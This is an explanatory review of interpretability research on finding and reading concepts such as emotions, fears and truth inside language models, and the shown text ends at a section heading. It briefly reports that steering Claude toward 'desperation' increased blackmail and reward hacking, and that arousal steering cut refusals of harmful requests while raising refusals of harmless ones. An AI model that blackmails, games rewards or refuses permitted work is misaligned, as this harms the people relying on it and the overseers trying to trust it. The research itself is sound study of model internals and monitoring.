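# Whether high-level concepts can be located and read inside large language models

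## What it means to locate and read a concept inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text it is given. Interpretability researchers study those lists to learn what information about the input they contain. Some of what they look for is simple, such as whether a word is a verb. Abstract concepts are harder to find. These are categories or properties that can apply to many different inputs, such as sarcasm, fear, truth or "this is a test". Researchers locate a concept by finding a pattern in the numbers that corresponds to it, and they read the concept by using that pattern to tell correctly whether it applies to a new input.

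The practical reason for reading concepts inside a model is that its text can mislead. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built detectors for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation inside several open models. They rejected a simpler monitor, a second model that judges the first one's text, partly because it has access only to language and would miss cases where the first model writes one thing and computes another.

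### From tokens to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has its own list of numbers, and the model first looks up the list for every token in the text. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the Toronto group's study, each list has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money.

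The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the arithmetic for a transformer, the standard design for such models. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: at "bank" it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what they hold, and adds the result to the list at "bank". If "river" came earlier, this is how its influence arrives. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer amounts to

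x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the list of numbers at the final position with a stored list for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each block adds to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers in that stream at one layer and one position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. They also note that if the whole space of activations were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there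 is no reason to expect a single number in the list, such as the 1,207th, to mean anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of activations that can involve all 4,096 numbers at once.

Abdelwahab and colleagues' detectors did about as well as a coin toss when applied to the list of numbers fetched for a sentence's last token, before any layer had run. They did far better at every later layer. The last word of a sentence rarely conveys envy by itself, so the layers have to combine information from the earlier words to represent it.

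### Concepts as directions

The simplest way to find a direction is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on sentences that express envy and sentences that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. If the average were (2, 1, 0) with envy and (0, 1, 0) without it, the direction would be (2, 0, 0).

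Suppose a new sentence produces the activation (1.5, 3, 0). Only the first number affects the reading, because the direction has zeros elsewhere. The first numbers of the two averages are 2 and 0, so the halfway mark is 1. Since 1.5 is above that mark, the researcher reads envy as present. The 3 in the second place makes no difference, even though it is unlike anything in either average. With real activations, the researcher multiplies the activation and the direction number by number and adds up the products. Here that gives 3, which is above the 2 for the halfway point (1, 1, 0).

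Researchers can also use the same direction to alter the model's activations and see what happens to the output. Steering adds the direction while the model runs, which turns the envy-free average (0, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 0). Ablation removes the component along it, which turns (1.5, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0).

The other common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen label from the model's activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues used linear probes, which have one weight for each number in the activation, and counted any output above 0.5 as "present". The weights of a linear probe also form a direction, but this direction is found by minimising errors on labelled examples, so the probe will use whatever separates those examples, whether or not it is what the researchers meant to detect.

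All of this assumes that models represent concepts as directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, described as "a piece of widely believed folk wisdom". Its best-known early support came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". Even that early evidence was mixed. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

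*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the modern statement of the idea that an activation is a sum of features, each one a direction multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A feature can depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, but the last step, from features to activation, must be linear. The paper also proposed that networks fit in so many features through superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons (individual computing units) by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then looks like a faint trace of others, and the network can tolerate that noise as long as few features are active at once. Researchers still dispute how well this describes real language models.

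Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three ideas that "linear" had covered. The first is that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ by parallel steps, the second is that a linear probe can measure a concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change a concept without changing others. To connect these ideas, they defined a concept as a factor of variation that can change in isolation. Sex and language can vary separately, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

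The link between parallel steps and probing takes one line. Write λ for the model's final activation and γ(y) for the stored list of word y. The model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where the dot is the multiply-and-add operation from the envy example. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and take the logarithm:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

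If every female-minus-male difference points the same way, that direction can serve as a probe, because it gives the odds for every such pair up to a positive scale factor. Steering is harder because the direction to add belongs to the space of contexts, while the king/queen difference belongs to the space of words. Park and colleagues show that the two directions match under a particular way of measuring angles, which puts freely varying concepts at right angles. They estimate this measure from the statistics of the model's vocabulary.

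In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park et al. tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, mostly grammatical and lexical ones such as plural nouns, countries and capitals, or English and French. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. Steering also worked in the examples they show. After "Long live the", the model's top choice was "king", with "queen" fourth. Adding more of the male-to-female direction moved "queen" to first place and "king" out of the top five. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. later extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and checked it on more than 900 of them.

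However, the theory covers only the final layer, where the model converts activations into token probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. They also collect counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature is a direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weak claim, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, so that an experiment could refute it.

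### Othello-GPT: a concept in the model's own terms

The classic example of how a search for a direction can go wrong involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each token named the square of one move, and the model was given neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games, from the training data.

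To test whether the model had learned to keep track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. These results seemed to show that the model represented the board, but not as directions, which would have been strong evidence against the linear hypothesis.

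Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was suspicious of such powerful tools, since a strong enough probe can compute the board by itself. He found a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each once the colours swap, so it tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes succeeded when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty". On the same network, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured up to 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white labels.

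A difference of means shows why the old labels, black and white, failed. Suppose a disc pushes the activation by +d when it belongs to the player about to move and by −d when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then contributes +d on black's turns and −d on white's, which averages to about zero. A white disc also averages to about zero, so the difference between the two averages is about zero, even though the activation contained the information at every move. Nanda guesses that the non-linear probe had picked up two simple facts, whose turn it was and whose disc it was, and combined them.

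The result has held up fairly well in other models and in chess. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar linear representations in chess models and treats them as a general property of networks that track a hidden state.

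### Four questions for any reading

A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations. A high score alone does not establish much, because the concept may be predictable from the input without the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. In one experiment, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about four-fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling. The score fell because the new data were less informative, not because the model had got worse at using them. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, including the Othello work, using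 a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held, but the text itself largely explained others. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game, without looking inside the model, is right 61.8% of the time, so a score of 75% for black and white is less impressive than it sounds.

Information can sit in an activation without affecting the output, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc in the model's internal board, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that this model uses its internal board, but the result does not carry over to every model in which a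 probe succeeds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version whose activations encode the board about as well as those of the full model. It finds a legal move about 95% of the time but does not use that encoding to choose its moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a similar gap in other game-playing models. The probe agreed with the true board better than the model's own moves did, and the probe and the moves relied on nearly independent parts of the activation.

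A direction can also be just one of several causes of a model's output. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests a shortcut that doesn't rely on the full board. Yet editing the model's internal representation of the board still changes its moves at that stage of the game.

A direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. "Black" was the wrong label for Othello-GPT, and the probe's low score exposed the error. A wrong label is more dangerous when the probe scores well. Park and colleagues note that if the French text in the examples were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect maleness and still score well. Abdelwahab and colleagues guard against this by writing examples in pairs that share a sentence template. For instance, "I aim to reach a million followers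 this year" counts as ambition, and its partner, "I need the followers to see this", does not. Pairing removes cues from sentence structure, but the probe might still respond to any stated target, ambitious or not. Only tests on quite different text could settle that.

A finding may not be unique, since another method might divide up the same activations differently. Part of the reason is that, as Park and colleagues show, one can stretch or skew all the final-layer activations, adjust the model's word vectors to compensate, and leave every output probability unchanged. Training gives no reason to prefer one version over another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference of means and a probe respond to such a change in opposite ways. If both start as (1, 1, 0) and the first number of every activation doubles, the difference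 of means becomes (2, 1, 0), but the probe must become (0.5, 1, 0) to give the same readings. The two directions now differ, though the model's behaviour has not changed. Angles between concepts, which researchers often cite as evidence that two ideas are related, depend on the same arbitrary choice.

Not every finding depends on the choice of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Whether a concept has a direction may therefore be determined by the model's outputs, even where the direction's coordinates are not. Findings also depend on the kind of structure a method looks for. A method that looks for single directions will return one for "Tuesday", while a method that allows for planes will find the circle formed by the days of the week.

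### Knowledge that the trainers do not have

Li and colleagues could train and score their probes because a short program computes the true board from the moves. The more ambitious hope for interpretability is to learn something from a model when its trainers have no correct answers to check it against. That hope covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

In one case, no human knows the fact. A chess program might rely on a pattern that no grandmaster has described, or a model trained on protein sequences might respond to a structure that biologists have not named. Nobody can train an ordinary probe for it because there are no labelled examples. Researchers have to confirm it outside the model, for example by running a laboratory experiment or by teaching the pattern to a chess expert and seeing whether the expert's play improves.

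In the other case, the model has the fact but the person asking cannot check it. Someone might ask a model about a contract in a language they do not read. A translator could check the answer in minutes, but the questioner cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Reading the activations would help if it gave evidence independent of the text. It is hard to show that a direction in the activations tracks what is true rather than what the questioner would readily believe, because the questioner cannot label the cases where the two differ.

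The researchers already understood everything about Othello that the model had learned, but they were surprised that it stored the board in terms of "mine" and "yours." An unfamiliar encoding of a familiar fact can look like a discovery about the world. A probe score can't distinguish the two, so the supposed discovery has to be tested against the world.

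## Finding five hundred named concepts from labelled examples

Nobody disputes the labels on an Othello probe, because a program can compute the board. No program can compute a concept such as fear of marriage, so researchers have to write examples of it. The largest search of this kind, published in *Science* in February 2026 by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues, covered 512 concepts. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the concepts fell into five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), moods such as "boastful", experts such as a medievalist, personas such as Ada Lovelace, and fondness for places such as Boston. The team worked on open models, including Llama and DeepSeek. Finding one concept took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on a single graphics processor,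 according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

### How a recursive feature machine finds a direction

The search starts from labelled prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use the same method. In one example, they take 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts, labelled 1, begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The other half, labelled 0, have no such instruction. For each prompt, the researchers record the activation at every layer, at one token near the end.

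They then fit a separate predictor, called a recursive feature machine, at each layer. It uses a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training activations. At first, all 4,096 numbers in the activation count equally towards similarity, although most probably have nothing to do with marriage.

To find out which ones matter, the algorithm computes the predictor's gradient at each training example. The gradient is a list of 4,096 slopes, one for each number in the activation, and each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes as that number increases. Multiplying every slope by every other slope gives a square table, and averaging the tables over all n examples gives the matrix

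M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where f is the predictor and xᵢ is the activation for example i. The algorithm then goes back and measures similarity differently. The squared distance between two activations x and z becomes (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z), so differences that had no effect on the prediction stop counting. It fits the predictor again with the new distances, computes a new M, and repeats the cycle several times, hence "recursive".

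The concept's direction is the leading eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the predictor's average squared slope is largest. Suppose activations had two numbers and the gradients at two examples were (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The 2 and the −2 cancel in the average gradient, which is (0, 1), but their squares don't cancel in M, which has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. The leading direction is therefore (1, 0). So the method picks up a number that strongly affects the prediction, even if the effect changes sign between examples. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so the procedure returns the probe's own weights. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the researchers need the labels to decide which end of the direction means "afraid".

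Each layer now has its own direction. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the layer's direction to every token's activation, at nearly every layer. To detect a concept, they measure how far a new activation lies along the leading directions at each layer. A final predictor, also trained on labelled examples, combines these measurements into one score.

### Detection and steering results

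Beaglehole and colleagues tested detection on three collections of harmful, toxic and dishonest content. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of bad items it catches, and which reaches 1 for a perfect detector. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two judge models for comparison:

| Detector | Harmful | Toxic | Dishonest |
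|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines at each layer, combined by linear regression | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| Recursive feature machines at each layer, combined by another one | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| Linear regression at each layer, combined by linear regression | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.884 |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.845 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

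Reading Llama's activations worked better than prompting Llama, by a wide margin for harmful and toxic content and a small one for dishonest content. The recursive feature machine accounts for only part of this advantage, since plain linear regression came close in every column. A model built for the toxicity benchmark scored 0.772, higher than all of these detectors. The comparison with the judges also slightly favours the detectors, which were trained on labelled examples, while the judges were given only a question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

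The steering results are more striking. To translate Python programs into JavaScript, the researchers prompted Llama and Gemma models to restate each program while adding a "JavaScript" direction. They used GPT-4o to grade the translations, then ran 15 that had received top marks. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other worked after someone removed a stray bracket. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the main lines of variation without using labels, produced no valid programs. In another test, the team added a direction for the American footballer Cam Newton and asked Llama whether Newton was born in America. The answer was that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta, whereas a direction from linear regression led to an answer that Newton had invented baseball.

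According to MIT News, the method can find and steer more than 500 concepts in some of the largest models. But when Davarmanesh and colleagues ran the 512-concept benchmark on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the original settings, steering succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts. It worked for 99% of the moods but only about 10% of the fears.

The problem came from the choice of token at which activations were read. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the original study had read its activations at the last of these. When Davarmanesh and colleagues read them at the first instead, success on fears rose to about 75%, and success on moods fell to about 73%. They then chose, for each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction, which raised the overall success rate to 78.2%.

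A second change dealt with the labels. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the original method labelled both prompts 1. Replacing the 1s with a measure of the token's attention to the instruction brought the total to about 95%. Hundreds of concepts had seemed to be missing from the model only because the researchers had looked in the wrong place, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

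Even when the method succeeds, the direction it finds may represent following an instruction, because the positive prompts told the model to be afraid of marriage. The direction might not activate when the model reads about a nervous groom in a novel. UC San Diego also notes that the team could not test closed models such as Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has access to its internals, and its researchers took an approach that avoids naming the concept.

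### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues looked for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) describes the procedure most clearly in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, which repeated it on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Claude wrote twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion. Every emotion had the same topics, so a story about desperation and one about calm could be set in the same situation.

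The researchers ran each story through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. The resulting emotion vector is a difference of means, with all the other emotions serving as the contrast. To clean the vectors, they ran the model on dialogues with no emotional content, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the activations, and removed those directions from every vector.

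The 171 vectors differed most along a direction that ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, a scale psychologists call valence. This direction accounted for about 27% of their variation, and positions along it correlated with human ratings of the same emotions at 0.81. The next direction accounted for about 14% and matched arousal, the scale from calm to agitated, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists have arranged human emotions on these two axes since about 1980, but the procedure did not specify either axis.

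Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude with these vectors. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), adding the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to resort to blackmail and to reward hacking (getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task), while adding the "calm" vector made both less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions", referring to their role in behaviour.

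Hollowell's replication supported the arrangement but did not test the steering. In Gemma, the first two directions accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72 and held up across layers and smaller sets of emotions. Arousal reached 0.67 only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so the Gemma result concerns emotion as Claude writes it.

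Hollowell also measured the correlations before the first layer, using only the lists of numbers that Gemma looks up for each token. The correlation was already 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal. So a good part of the valence result comes from the words in the stories, while the layers build most of the arousal result from context.

Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to a token that carries no emotional meaning of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the strongest response fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Earlier work had found that models gather the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names, which may partly explain this. For monitoring, the vectors pick out emotional stretches of text fairly well, but the single most active word can be misleading.

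### Control tasks and the dead salmon

All these detectors learn from labelled examples. An old objection to this method is that a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights might learn the task by itself, using the model's activations only as a record of the words.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on might use grammatical information in the activations, or it might have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. To tell these apart, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that scores well on them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that gets 97% of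 the real labels and 92% of the random ones right has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a low value suggests that one cannot tell what the probe used. This is a weaker claim than saying the information is absent.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single fixed label, so a pure memoriser does best, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe's score on the random labels dropped substantially when it read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the model as well as the probe. A model that keeps words easy to tell apart makes random labels easier to memorise, and its probes can therefore look unselective largely because of the model.

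Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes used activations from a model's written reasoning to predict success or failure on the question. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes beat their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

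Abdelwahab and colleagues, who built the detectors for ambition and envy, also trained probes on random labels and random inputs. They cut the probes from 4,096 weights to fewer than 80, and accuracy stayed good. A probe that small has little room to memorise thousands of sentences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes the objection further. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner had measured so many small regions that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions tested.

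The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. Several patterns in its activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but the probe succeeds because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. The word "terrible" still leaves its own trace in the activations, and a probe with labelled examples can learn which label goes with that trace. The information it finds is real, but it comes from the sentence rather than the network. Other methods, including the sparse autoencoders that later sections describe, also find tidy-looking features in random networks.

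Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and reporting how far the trained one exceeds them. Twenty copies can be enough, since a trained network that scores higher than all of them gives a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 0.05. In the team's own tests, the comparison removed some false findings and made many effects much smaller. Other baselines, such as Hollowell's check on the lists of numbers before the first layer, test something narrower. Valence passed that check, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

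None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In the one-layer Othello model, a probe found information that the model did not use. Méloux and colleagues list a separate kind of error, in which researchers show that a concept can be decoded from a network and then report that the network computes it.

### What steering adds and where it falls short

Steering is the natural response to both parts of the objection. If a direction were an accident of the classifier, adding it to the activations should produce noise or have no effect, rather than produce working JavaScript.

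Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built emotion directions for Llama and Qwen models from a large collection of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions, then derived a valence axis and an arousal axis from those directions. Steering the models toward lower arousal raised refusals on one set of harmless questions from 20% to 86%, and steering them toward higher arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Adding nine random directions in the same way had no systematic effect.

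The direction of steering therefore matters, and Sun and colleagues propose a mundane explanation for why a calmer model refuses more, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to contain words such as "sorry" and "can't", while compliant answers begin with "sure" or "here". These two groups of words lie in different parts of the valence and arousal plane, so steering within that plane makes one group more likely and the other less.

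The formula for the odds of one word against another shows how this could work. Let v be the steering direction and α its strength. Adding αv to the final activation changes the log-odds of "sure" against "sorry" by

α v · (γ(sure) − γ(sorry))

where γ is, as before, the stored list for a word. The user's request appears nowhere in this expression. If the dot product is 1 and α is 2, the odds of "sure" go up about sevenfold, whether the question concerns cake or explosives. Once the reply has begun with "sure", the model will tend to continue in the same vein. Steering at an earlier layer is more complicated, but much of what it adds can travel along the residual stream to the end.

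Steering along random directions does not rule this out. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the difference between "sure" and "sorry", so it would barely change their relative odds under either explanation. A stricter control would steer along a direction chosen only to shift the same words by the same amount, and test whether refusals change as much. The blackmail result needs a similar control. A "desperate" vector may change how the model evaluates its options, or it may only make desperate-sounding words more likely, with the blackmail following from what the model has already written. The second explanation seems less natural for a plan with many steps, but the steering result alone does not exclude it.

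Even without the problem of word choice, steering only partly shows whether a model uses a direction. It shows what happens when somebody adds the direction, but the model might normally produce the same behaviour without using it. Ablation is a closer test because it removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour is impaired. However, Méloux and colleagues point out that networks often have backup routes, so when one component is removed, another can take over and preserve the behaviour, even if the first component had been producing it.

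A direction can steer a model well without detecting the concept well. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared directions from recursive feature machines with directions produced by fine-tuning, which adjusts a direction until the model gives the desired output. Across eleven tasks, the recursive feature machine's directions were good for both steering and detection, while the fine-tuned ones were mainly good for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that one direction can do both, and leave the reason as an open question. English and Chinese text are easy to tell apart, for example, but there is no obvious reason why the direction that separates them should also make a model translate. A direction that works for both steering and detection has better support than one that works for only one of them.

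### Concepts without a stable direction

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard for whether a model has a concept. They argue that if a model represents "antonym", its activations should be similar whether the task is in English or French, and whether it is open-ended or multiple choice. They gave Llama 3.1 models short series of example pairs, such as hot and cold, then big and small, followed by a word whose pair the model had to supply.

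For each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block, they compared the outputs for every pair of prompts. They scored each head by how strongly the similarity of its outputs correlated with whether the prompts shared a concept. The best head scored 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. They then added up the outputs of the top three heads to get what they call a concept vector.

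A concept can be decoded from these vectors even when it has little effect on the model's answer. The concept vector sometimes matched the right concept when the answer was wrong. The heads that most affected the answer were often not the ones that produced the concept vector. Their combined output, known as a function vector, changed with the format of the question, so it was less general than the concept vector. But in a prompt with no worked examples, adding a function vector got the larger Llama model to do the task 58% of the time, against 2% for a concept vector. Concept vectors did have some influence. When the examples in a prompt mixed antonyms with translations, adding the antonym vector made the model more likely to give antonyms, and a vector taken from French prompts worked about as well as one from English.

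For "previous" and "next", Opiełka and colleagues found no such representation. They used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and made-up rows of letters or words in which the answer was the item just before or after a star. No head scored above 0.16. The activations grouped by the type of list or by whether the items were letters or words, never by the idea of coming next. Yet the larger model got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the made-up rows right.

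Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only for linear representations in two models of one family. The circle of weekdays found in other models suggests how such a search could have missed something. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single direction can represent "next". The steering results for fears are another reason for caution about a failed search.

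In this case, however, the model's behaviour is consistent with the activations. Opiełka and colleagues gave the larger model an alphabet and one example in which the last letter of a string moved forward one place, then asked it to do the same to another string. It was right 35% of the time with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of order, and 0% with ten out of order, even though the prompt included the new order.

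## Looking for a direction that separates true from false statements

Truth is the hardest concept to read from a model because what is true, what people say, and what the model has stored usually coincide. All three agree on "Paris is in France", so a probe that scores well on such sentences could be tracking any of them, or only how naturally the words follow one another.

### Contrast-consistent search

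Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers take yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both texts through the model and record the activations. One text in each pair is true, but the method has no information about which.

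The two activations also differ for a trivial reason, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Write x+ for the "Yes" text and x− for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

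[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is near zero.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats. The first term of the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45. A probe that gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also has a loss of 0.05, so training can sort the texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the two groups was more accurate.

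The method's accuracy averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

A test with misleading prompts mattered more than the four-point gain. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that the activations still held the right answer when the output was wrong. The misleading series barely affected most of the models. UnifiedQA's drop may also have come from the unfamiliar format, since a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

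### Arbitrary features with the same loss

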